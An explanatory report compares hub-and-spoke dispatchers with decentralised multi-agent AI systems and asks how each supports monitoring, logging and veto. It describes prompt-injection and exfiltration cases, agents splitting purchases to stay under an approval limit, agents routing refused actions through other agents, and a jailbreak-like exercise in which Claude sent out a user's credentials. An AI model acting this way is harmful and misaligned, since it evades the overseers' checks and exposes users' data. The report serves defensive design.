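# Central Dispatchers and Oversight in Multi-Agent AI Systems

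## What is a central dispatcher, and why do builders remove it?

A central dispatcher is the component of a multi-agent AI system that splits a task into parts, assigns them to agents and collects the results. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools such as a web browser or payment system, and observes the result. For example, an agent can look up the facts for an email, write it and send it, while a chatbot only drafts it. The dispatcher is often an agent itself. Engineers also call it an orchestrator, manager, lead or main agent.

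People use several agents instead of one for two main reasons. First, language models work less well as the text they have to process grows. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani (2026) gives the example of a project manager's strategic notes, which only get in the way of an agent trying to fix a web page's styling. Second, departments automate their own work separately and then find that their agents need to work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that processes new hires and needs the IT department's agent to open accounts and the finance department's agent to set up payroll.

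In a hub-and-spoke system, agents communicate only with the dispatcher, while in a peer-to-peer system they find, message and bargain with each other directly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), peers can coordinate by bidding for tasks (as in the Contract Net, an early bidding scheme), passing news from neighbour to neighbour, or reaching agreement in small groups. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats mixtures of the two as a separate class, in which a central planner sets the overall direction and the agents below it settle the details.

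Builders usually start with a hub-and-spoke design. *InconLens* (2026) ranks centralised systems among the most widely used in practice, and Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends the pattern to teams new to the field. The design is appealing because one component holds the plan and the state of the work, data follows known paths, and people can see what is going on by looking in one place. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) says the hub suits work that people supervise closely because of this transparency.

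### An order for 40 laptops

For example, a company needs 40 laptops for new staff. It runs a dispatcher and three agents: a stock agent that reads the inventory, a budget agent that tracks what each department may spend, and a purchasing agent that prepares orders. An outside supplier has its own sales agent, and an outside carrier has an agent that books deliveries.

A manager types the request to the dispatcher, which sends or receives every message in the exchange. The dispatcher queries the stock agent, which finds no spare machines, and the budget agent, which returns a ceiling of $48,000. The dispatcher passes both answers to the purchasing agent, which drafts a request for a quote, and sends the draft to the supplier's sales agent. The quote is $1,250 a laptop, or $50,000 in total, which is over the ceiling. The dispatcher forwards it to the purchasing agent, receives a counter-offer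 and forwards that to the sales agent, which settles at $1,190 a laptop, or $47,600. The dispatcher then has the budget agent reserve the money, places the order, and books a delivery slot with the carrier's agent.

Without the dispatcher, the manager gives the request to the purchasing agent, which queries the stock and budget agents itself, finds the supplier's sales agent in a directory and bargains with it. The sales agent contacts the carrier's agent to fix a collection time, and the carrier's agent messages the stock agent about when someone can receive the pallets. A quote and a counter-offer take two messages instead of four, because neither goes through the dispatcher. The messages between the sales agent and the carrier's agent don't pass through any machine that the buyer owns.

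Agents can also coordinate without addressing each other, through a shared database, task list or forum that all of them read and write. The stock agent posts that there are no spare machines, the budget agent posts the spending limit, and the purchasing agent reads both when it needs them. Computer scientists call the classic form of this shared workspace a blackboard. A system with a blackboard can still have a dispatcher. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) proposes a system in which agents communicate only through the board, but a control unit that relies on a language model picks which of them act.

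### Assigning work, carrying messages, holding the power to act

The dispatcher in the laptop order did three jobs. It assigned work to the agents, which is why it is called a dispatcher. It also carried the messages; a component that does only this is called a relay. Finally, only the dispatcher could place the order. A component is called a gateway if every action on the outside world must pass through it and it can refuse the action.

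These jobs can be separated. The company could let its agents bargain freely and still keep a gateway, by giving no agent the password to the supplier account and having the ordering system reject any order without money reserved for it. It could drop the dispatcher but send all messages through one mail server that stores a copy of each. It could also keep a dispatcher that hands out tasks but give every agent its own payment card, in which case the system would look centralised on a diagram even though the dispatcher could not stop a purchase.

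Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with agents, is an example of such a split. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature in which a lead session starts several "teammates". The lead can assign tasks, but teammates can also claim them from a shared list, where a file lock prevents two agents from taking the same one. Teammates message each other directly through mailbox files on the user's computer. However, all permission requests appear in the lead's session, where the user answers them. A teammate's message never counts as the user's consent, and the rules forbid an agent to pass a refused action to another agent. In the tool's automatic mode, a classifier model also checks whether each message is acceptable before it is delivered.

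The way that product handles plans shows why the jobs need separate names. When a teammate submits a plan, the software immediately approves it in the lead's session without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through permission checks. Plan approval therefore blocks nothing, and the effective control is the gateway that checks those later actions.

### Why builders leave the hub

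The hub seems like the better design if we count only communication channels. Connecting n agents to a hub takes n links. If any agent may talk to any other, there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, because each of the n agents can pair with n−1 others and multiplying the two counts each pair twice. The laptop order has five agents besides the dispatcher, so there are 5 links with a hub and 10 possible pairs without one. Adding an insurer's agent raises these to 6 links and 15 pairs. With a thousand agents, there are 1,000 links and 499,500 pairs.

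These are possible channels, and real systems usually use fewer of them, since the carrier's agent has no reason to message the budget agent. But in multi-agent debate, each agent reads every other agent's answer in each round. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this comes to n(n−1) messages a round, or 30 for six agents. A shared workspace needs only n links, the same as a hub, but has no authority over the agents. This partly explains why so many systems without a dispatcher use a shared workspace.

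The first argument against the hub is delay, because all n links end there and messages queue. Suppose a dispatcher needs ten seconds to read and route each message, so it handles six a minute. A thousand agents that each send one message an hour produce almost 17 a minute, so the backlog grows for as long as they keep working.

The hub itself also spends time waiting. Mao and colleagues, at Stanford, timed four agents on one long task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of problems that agents solve at a live command line. With Claude Code's built-in hub-and-spoke arrangement, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for the agents under it. In the researchers' own system, DeLM, agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. DeLM replaces the main agent with a task queue and a shared log. Each open task goes to the first agent that claims it. Agents publish findings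 and failed approaches to the log as they work. They don't edit old entries, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a new entry describing it.

That was a single, favourable task. Over ten long Terminal-Bench tasks with the model Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents reached 93% accuracy in an average of 65 minutes, while a single Claude Code session reached 82% in 131 minutes. When Claude Code was told to use its own subagents (agents that work under the main one), the cost rose by half and accuracy was slightly lower, at 80%. OpenAI's coding tool Codex benefited more from its hub, running 1.34 times faster with subagents at the same accuracy, but at 2.9 times the cost. Mao and colleagues chose the ten tasks for their length, so the figures describe work where coordination helps most.

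Two other results from the same experiments complicate the case for removing the dispatcher. When any one of DeLM's coordination mechanisms was removed, two agents were only about as fast as one, which suggests that the speedup comes more from these mechanisms than from the dispatcher's absence. Accuracy also fell by three to four points with four agents instead of two. Each agent built less of its solution itself, and a defect in one shared result could spoil several submissions.

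Another weakness of the hub is that the dispatcher, like any model, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. It has to keep track of the whole job, so it summarises, and summaries lose details. If the sales agent's quote holds only for laptops with a US keyboard, and the dispatcher passes on "$1,190 each, in stock", the purchasing agent won't know about the restriction. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced only 32.4% of failures in four kinds of multi-agent system to the agents doing the work, and a substantial majority to the dispatcher.

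Their explanation uses scheduling entropy, a measure of how undecided the dispatcher is about which agent should act next. If it gives agent i the probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is zero when the dispatcher is certain. With seven agents, the number in their experiments, it reaches its maximum of about 2.8 bits when all seven look equally suitable. Over the steps t of a task they fit the curve

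H(t) = A·e^(−γt)·sin(ωt + φ) + β·ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is an oscillation that dies away as the dispatcher works out which agent should do what. The second grows as the task history accumulates in the context, and β measures how badly a given model handles that history. H₀ is a constant baseline. On a long task the growing term dominates, and the dispatcher's choices become less certain the longer it works. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because the logarithm grows without limit while the entropy of a choice among seven agents has a maximum, but the test runs stopped at 20 steps. Zhu and colleagues also found that models which reason at length, though strong on isolated tasks, frequently failed as dispatchers because their context filled up. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, date from 2025 or earlier, and it is an open question how much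 of the effect remains in models from late 2026.

The dispatcher is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, the laptop order stops, which is easy to notice. It is worse if the dispatcher keeps running but changes 40 laptops to 400. It then sends the error to every agent at once, and the agents cannot easily catch it because, as Reid and colleagues observe, they generally cannot see the full task.

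Errors can also spread between peers. The same researchers, from Australia's Gradient Institute, describe a hypothetical supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The procurement agent then places rush orders for 105,000 units' worth of materials. The example has no dispatcher, and each agent accepts what the previous one passed along. Removing the dispatcher removes one component whose failure stops everything, but builders still need another way to keep errors from spreading.

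The last reason is that organisations dealing with each other often have no centre that both trust, which would be true even if dispatchers were instant and infallible. In the hub-and-spoke version of the laptop order, the buyer's dispatcher exchanged messages with the supplier's sales agent, but it could not assign that agent work, read its instructions or learn the lowest price it would accept, because the supplier would never allow it. Each firm can run a hub internally, but the two hubs, or the agents behind them, deal with each other as peers unless both firms agree to trade through a third party. Standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for messages between agents from different makers, exist for such dealings.

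### Forty-five agents and a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of what agents can do with a shared workspace and no dispatcher. The task was to find security flaws in software. The usual method sends out many agents separately, each assigned its own stretch of code. For comparison, the researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each, and the same 15 open-source projects to search. The agents had a forum for coordinating and were told to review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each submitted flaw was real and new.

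With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 vulnerabilities on a budget of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the independent agents found 21 on a budget of 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability for the group and 310,000, or three times as many, for the independent agents.

Most of that advantage comes from where the agents looked. About half of the group's findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents were confined to. Anthropic judged the cost per finding to be comparable within the core code. The model also mattered a great deal, as a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

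The forum's main benefit seems to have been that agents could choose their own work. Agents in the group went where flaws looked easiest to find, built themselves tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up under both methods, so someone who wanted to find the most flaws would run both.

The experiment provides little evidence about dispatchers, because neither side had one while it worked. It compared agents that could talk to each other with agents that could not. One job also remained central, since the arbiter made the final decision on what counted. Mistakes matter less in bug-hunting, because an agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt another agent's search. Anthropic's researchers found coordination much harder where agents build on each other's output.

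### Where deployed systems stand in late 2026

Coding tools have moved furthest from the pure hub. In Codex, as OpenAI's *Subagents* described it in May 2026, the main agent starts the others, routes instructions to them, waits for all the results and returns a single answer. By default it keeps at most six agent threads open, and the agents it starts cannot start more of their own. An action that needs fresh approval fails if no user is there to give it. But an optional second version was already available by then. In *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) explains that agents in the original design could return results only to their parent, and that the update gives each agent an address and lets them message one another.

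Claude Code's teams are still experimental, and users have to switch them on, but a looser feature is on by default in current versions. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced this feature, which lets separate sessions, each started and steered by the user, find and message each other, sometimes on the model's own initiative. There is no dispatcher. Anthropic's servers relay messages between sessions on different computers, but messages between sessions on the same computer never pass through them, according to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*. Each session keeps its own permission checks, so in effect each session acts as its own gateway.

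In all these cases one user owns every agent. Personal agents go further. Instinct, the best known, has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, and it books travel, cancels subscriptions and shops for its user. It was still invitation-only at the end of September 2026, when its maker raised money at a valuation of $10 billion. Its user base was growing by 10 to 11% a day and it was handling purchases at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, according to *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) found it extremely good and slightly uncomfortable to live with.

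These agents have begun to contact each other. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) collects examples from September, such as a user who had his Instinct ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. Hylak doubts that a gateway can police such exchanges. Ordinary software protects data with fixed rules, for example by returning only the logged-in user's records. But a flatmate's agent could reasonably ask whether someone has bought dish soap lately, but not what their most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers come from the same list of orders, so a rule about access to the list would allow both questions or block both. Hylak expects the protection to come from the models instead, as a kind of social judgement.

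That argument is about what agents disclose, and it is weaker when applied to their actions. Payments and bookings still have to pass through some system, and 虎嗅网 reports that Instinct has a firewall for incoming content and a separate gatekeeper system for actions. Two Instinct agents also share an operator, which is not the case when an Instinct agent emails a rival company's agent.

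## What can an overseer see, record and stop at the dispatcher?

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a standard for judging checkpoints half a century before AI agents. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders off the system would not stop a person with a legitimate account from writing a program that reads files above their clearance. Anderson's panel therefore recommended a reference monitor, a checkpoint that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

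The panel set three conditions for the hardware and software that do the checking. They must run every time, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Any program that is allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must be just as tamper-proof and testable.

Anderson showed how a real system, the Honeywell HIS 635, failed. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that limit switched off. The check therefore did not run every time. Treating all of GCOS III as the checkpoint would not have fixed the design, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

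Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made the requirement to check every time a general design principle, called complete mediation. It requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. It should also avoid relying on saved results of earlier checks, because permissions change. If the budget agent confirmed $48,000 in the morning and the finance department cut the budget at noon, an order in the afternoon needs a new check.

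### Testing an AI dispatcher against the standard

A dispatcher that runs on a language model is far too large for an engineer to check line by line, as they could a short program. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

It isn't tamper-proof either, because the text it reads can change what it does. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. The supplier's sales agent could put such instructions in a quote. Recent models resist this well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with an automated check on their actions, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar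 mode of OpenAI's Codex. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Anderson warned that a system may still have flaws even when testers fail to break in.

The dispatcher's check runs every time only if agents have no other route to the outside world, such as their own payment card. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a way to close those routes for agents that manage cloud computing systems. The agents hold no lasting privileges, and every interface that can change the system accepts only a central broker's credentials.

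A check can also come too late. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Until early 2026, Claude Code read the folder's settings file before asking, so an attacker could put a command in that file that would run as soon as a developer opened the folder. Complete mediation covers start-up cases like this one.

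A gateway can meet Anderson's conditions more easily than a dispatcher can, because it doesn't have to understand the whole task. *Agenra* (2026) describes a small core program, with mathematically proved properties, that checks each tool call against the state of the task. Before the tool runs, the program deducts the call from a quota and uses up any required approval. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that such a monitor keeps an agent within its rules whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes only that the monitor intercepts every action and identifies its effects correctly.

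Such guarantees depend on the quality of the rules. Agenra's core confirms that an approval exists but cannot check whether the reviewer judged well. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, had a gateway that allowed traffic only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to Anthropic's servers under the attacker's account. The gateway allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a component that also checks whose account the request uses.

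### Monitoring, logging and veto

An overseer at the hub can do several things that become harder when agents deal with one another directly.

| Function | What the hub supplies | What disappears when agents talk directly |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A view across subtasks | Each overseer sees only some of the conversations |
| Logging: order of events | One record, in the order in which messages reached the hub | Logs sit on several machines with different clocks, and some messages may be in none of them |
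| Logging: delegation | The chain from a person's request to each agent's task | An agent may know only which agent asked it |
| Veto: approval | A place to hold an action until someone decides | The whole veto, unless a gateway controls the action |
| Veto: spending limits | One running total for all agents | Each agent can stay under its limit while the sum exceeds the budget |
| Veto: shutdown | A list of running agents and a way to stop them | Agents that other agents started may keep running unnoticed |

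Seeing all the subtasks helps an overseer when no single message looks wrong. Suppose the company requires a director to approve any purchase over $25,000, and the purchasing agent splits the 40 laptops into two orders of 20 that cost $23,800 each. Each order is under the limit, so only someone who sees both will notice that they total $47,600.

The hub is also a good place to check where an instruction came from. Without one, an agent three steps from the user can learn what the user wanted only from its neighbour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem with subagents. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction in the place where a user's request would appear, so anything the main agent asks for looks as if the user had authorised it. Claude Code therefore checks each task as the main agent hands it over, while the user's words are still available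 for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back, in case a malicious web page or file hijacked the subagent.

An overseer at the dispatcher sees only what passes through it, and much of the agents' reasoning and tool use stays in their own contexts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that even when every agent keeps a readable log, a reviewer may struggle to work out what the system as a whole did.

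A single central check can also reveal less than checks along the way. In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee ran three agents that answered questions together, first with one check on the final answer and then with a check after each agent. A language model graded how clearly the agents explained their reasoning. Over 50 questions, the version with one central check scored 0.37 out of 1, and the version with distributed checks scored 0.55. With distributed checks, each question took 102 seconds instead of 22. The test was small, and it is more relevant to where to put checks than to whether to have a dispatcher.

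#### The record

A hub can number messages as they arrive and store each task with the request that led to it. Investigators need this to find out which agent caused a failure and on whose authority. Reid and colleagues point out that a complete record may still leave it unclear which step was decisive, and that harm sometimes comes from many steps that were each reasonable, with no single agent at fault. It may also be impossible to find the responsible person if several agents share one account. A hub helps most with the simpler problem of missing messages.

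Suppose that agents deal directly, that each message has a 90% chance of ending up in some log, and that an incident spans eight messages. If those chances are independent, the probability of holding all eight is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. There is another 38% chance that exactly one message is missing, and it may be the one that explains the rest. To have a 90% chance of the full set, the company would need to capture 98.7% of all messages.

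If a hub's logging is down 10% of the time and the eight messages pass within a few minutes, there is roughly a 90% chance that it records all of them and a 10% chance that it records none. With independent logs that are each down 10% of the time, the chance of losing all eight is one in 100 million. Separate logs therefore nearly always preserve some of the messages, but they preserve all eight much less often than a hub does.

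Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send data to an outsider, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that record break-ins instead of preventing them, partly because a clever intruder can erase the traces. A dispatcher that keeps its own log has this weakness, because an intruder who takes control of it may also control the log.

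#### The power to stop

Enforcing a spending limit across agents requires a shared running total. If the company runs two purchasing agents and each tracks only its own orders, each can spend $47,600 and stay under the $48,000 ceiling, for a total of $95,200. A dispatcher can keep the running total, but so can the ordering system or another gateway.

Direct contact also lets agents get around a refusal. An agent that isn't allowed to place orders can ask one that is, and the receiving agent tends to assume the request is legitimate. Security engineers call the tricked agent a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it hands work on and checking that authority again at every sensitive action.

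A checkpoint that can only allow or refuse an action has to do so as soon as an agent proposes it, often while the source of the underlying instruction is uncertain. It will then block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can also hold an action and release it later. If the monitor eventually refuses the action, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had gone through. Kairos runs on the same machine as the agent, between the agent and the outside world, so it doesn't need a dispatcher.

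The list of running agents is harder to replace. When a dispatcher stops, the agents it started may keep working unless the stop order reaches them too. In a hub-and-spoke system, at least one component has a record of which agents those are.

### How the dispatcher itself fails

A dispatcher can misunderstand a task or leave something out when splitting it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks the company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that doesn't mention the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had needed to fill in a form instead, the empty field for the departure airport would have stopped the booking.

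Later agents seldom correct such mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. *Compiled AI* (2026) cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 records of agent runs, in which faulty specifications accounted for 41.8% of failures and poor coordination between agents for 36.9%.

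Overload affects safety as well as speed. When its context fills up, a dispatcher can lose a restriction stated twenty steps earlier, as Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-Code*. If that restriction was the $48,000 ceiling, the overseer loses that control even though no one removed it.

An attacker who takes over the dispatcher can misuse every agent under it, because those agents treat its instructions as the user's. The attack can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a routine-looking prompt into Claude Code. Its set-up steps included an instruction to read the colleague's login credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Checks that compare an action with the user's request found nothing unusual, because the instruction came from the user.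 Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and internet addresses the agent could reach would have prevented the theft.

The dispatcher also gathers private information. In the laptop order, it knows the buyer's spending ceiling and exchanges messages with the supplier's sales agent, which would gain from learning that figure. Language models do not reliably keep such information from the wrong party. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit instructions to protect it. One remedy is to give the agents placeholders instead of real values and have a separate trusted program fill in the values that each recipient may see.

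Whoever operates the dispatcher can read all of this information and decide which agents get work and which requests go unanswered. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as few components as possible among users, because a shared component has to satisfy all of them. A hostile operator can also use a dispatcher to split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group using Claude Code for espionage had split its work this way.

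### What happens when people approve every action

The simplest way to give a person a veto is to ask before each action. Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but required permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs that users were paying less attention. Users approved roughly 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's account of its containment methods. The figure was 97% in a count published in August 2026. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

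Anthropic tested people's attention directly. Through a research firm, it had 1,053 paid testers do a coding job in a test environment, and at one point replaced an ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share of blocked commands to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer normally would, so the study may underestimate how much a careful owner would catch, but this doesn't explain why the testers did worse as the session went on.

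Users also switch the checkpoint off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking them first. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests. The checkpoint therefore fails the 1972 standard, because it does not run every time.

Anthropic's automated check is a classifier, a model that only judges whether to allow an action. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip it. For other actions, a fast filter that errs towards blocking gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage then reasons about the actions it flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval for an action that should be blocked.

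In Anthropic's published tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

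When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks a person, so people deal with a few difficult cases instead of every command. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

People seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or usefulness rather than danger, but they show that users were reading the plans. A dispatcher is a natural place to ask for approval because it draws up the plan before any agent starts work.

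Adding agents leaves a reviewer less time for each decision. If ten agents each ask for permission 20 times an hour, one reviewer has 18 seconds per request. Even so, in a survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Compiled AI*, 68% let agents take at most ten steps before a person intervened. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

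### A dispatcher run by a model or by ordinary code

A dispatcher can be an ordinary program rather than a language model. The program can follow fixed rules for which agent runs next, how often to retry and when to stop, and call models only for the work itself.

Qi and colleagues argue for this design wherever the structure of a task is known in advance. A model picks each next step by sampling from a probability distribution, so it can get even a simple sequence wrong. Asked to summarise eight web pages, it may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas a loop in a program runs exactly eight times. The risk grows with the length of the task. If a model picks the right next step 99% of the time, the chance of 50 correct choices in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. (This treats every wrong choice as final, although models often notice a mistake and correct it.)

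A program can also keep each model's context short. In Qi and colleagues' design, an agent receives only the tasks directly above its own and a brief summary of finished work, so the text doesn't grow with every step. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their system completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, in 15 steps. The same model had scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The two systems may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting code in charge.

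Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, isolated the effect of having a model instead of code control the sequence of steps. Three models translated programs from a standard test suite for COBOL, an old language for business software, into Python, using the same instructions and tools under both kinds of control. The average share of correct test outputs was almost identical, for instance 96.6% under code and 96.4% under the model for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Code control did slightly better in the worst runs and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. Model control more often produced a translation that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The experiment used a single agent and models from 2025, so it is only indirect evidence about dispatchers for whole teams.

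Some developers switched from a model-run manager to code after the model performed poorly. Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record for a system that runs teams of agents, describes a competition in which a manager model had to keep the other agents supplied with work but regularly stalled and left them idle. Better prompts did not fix this. With 12 agents and a long task list, the manager's context also became very large and expensive. Bernstein's scheduler is now ordinary Python code that uses no tokens on coordination. It always makes the same choice given the same queue and agents, so developers can reproduce a bad decision and test the fix.

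The same record lists what the developers gave up. Their scheduler cannot detect an ambiguous task description or change the plan when a task shows it was wrong, so someone has to define each task clearly beforehand. A model is better suited to work whose steps nobody can list in advance, and Qi and colleagues concede that open-ended research may benefit from one. In the laptop order, the supplier might reply that it has only 30 laptops in stock but can offer a newer version at the same price. A program would need a rule for that reply, while a model could work out whom to ask.

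The code-run dispatcher comes closer to a reference monitor. Engineers can read and test it, and a hidden instruction in a supplier's quote can affect only the decisions that the program leaves to a model. However, it would pass the two orders of $23,800 unless someone had written a rule against splitting purchases, whereas a model might notice the split without such a rule. In Bernstein, a model still does one part of the dispatcher's job. If a user supplies only a general goal, the model divides it into tasks and writes them to a file, which a person can inspect and correct.

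## Do agent teams fail more often without a coordinator?

Builders expect a dispatcher to catch mistakes as well as hand out work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much it helps, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They compared five arrangements:

- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose answers the system joined together without comparing them
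- three agents under a dispatcher, which checked and combined their work over up to five rounds
- three peers, which debated the task for three rounds
- a hybrid team, with a dispatcher and some direct messages between agents

All five had the same tools and prompts and a similar total compute budget. The table leaves out the hybrid team and shows the percentage of tasks that each other team solved, averaged over the models.

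| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Dispatcher | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |
| Average | 45.5 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 |

Teams of peers did better than teams with a dispatcher on four of the six sets (web research, planning, office work and command-line tasks), but by only three to five points. The command-line and software tests used just 20 tasks per model, so differences there could easily be due to chance.

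In the planning tasks, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the blocks and crafted the wall. The dispatcher assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that a dispatcher limits this to 4.4-fold. The figure is 7.8 for peers and 5.1 for the hybrid team. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as one agent, because the single agent already failed more than half the tasks.

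The figures describe "trace-level" amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in records of the runs. The paper also defines a task-level version, which compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

Here P is the share of tasks solved. The averages in the table give an A of 1.14 (62.0/54.5) for independent agents, 1.03 for a team with a dispatcher, and 0.99 for peers. Kim and colleagues give task-level figures of about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level figure by itself also did not significantly predict success once they controlled for other measures of coordination.

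The independent teams lacked both a dispatcher and any step in which one agent checked another's answer. The paper's error rates help separate the two effects. The rate of self-contradiction was 16.8% for independent agents, 11.5% for peers and 9.1% for agents under a dispatcher. The rates of omitting information needed from earlier in the task were 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. Peers therefore achieved about 69% of the dispatcher's improvement on contradictions and 82% on omissions. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking, which doesn't require a dispatcher.

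### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Kim and colleagues' agents all worked towards the same goal, but agents that represent different people may not. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when such agents share a limited resource. Their 77 scenarios cover a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar and group orders or bookings. They ran up to five models in each setting, usually 20 times per scenario.

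The study compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It calls the single agent a coordinator, but that agent directs no others. It holds all the requests in one context and does all the work, so the comparison tests the effect of splitting users' requests between agents more than the effect of having a dispatcher.

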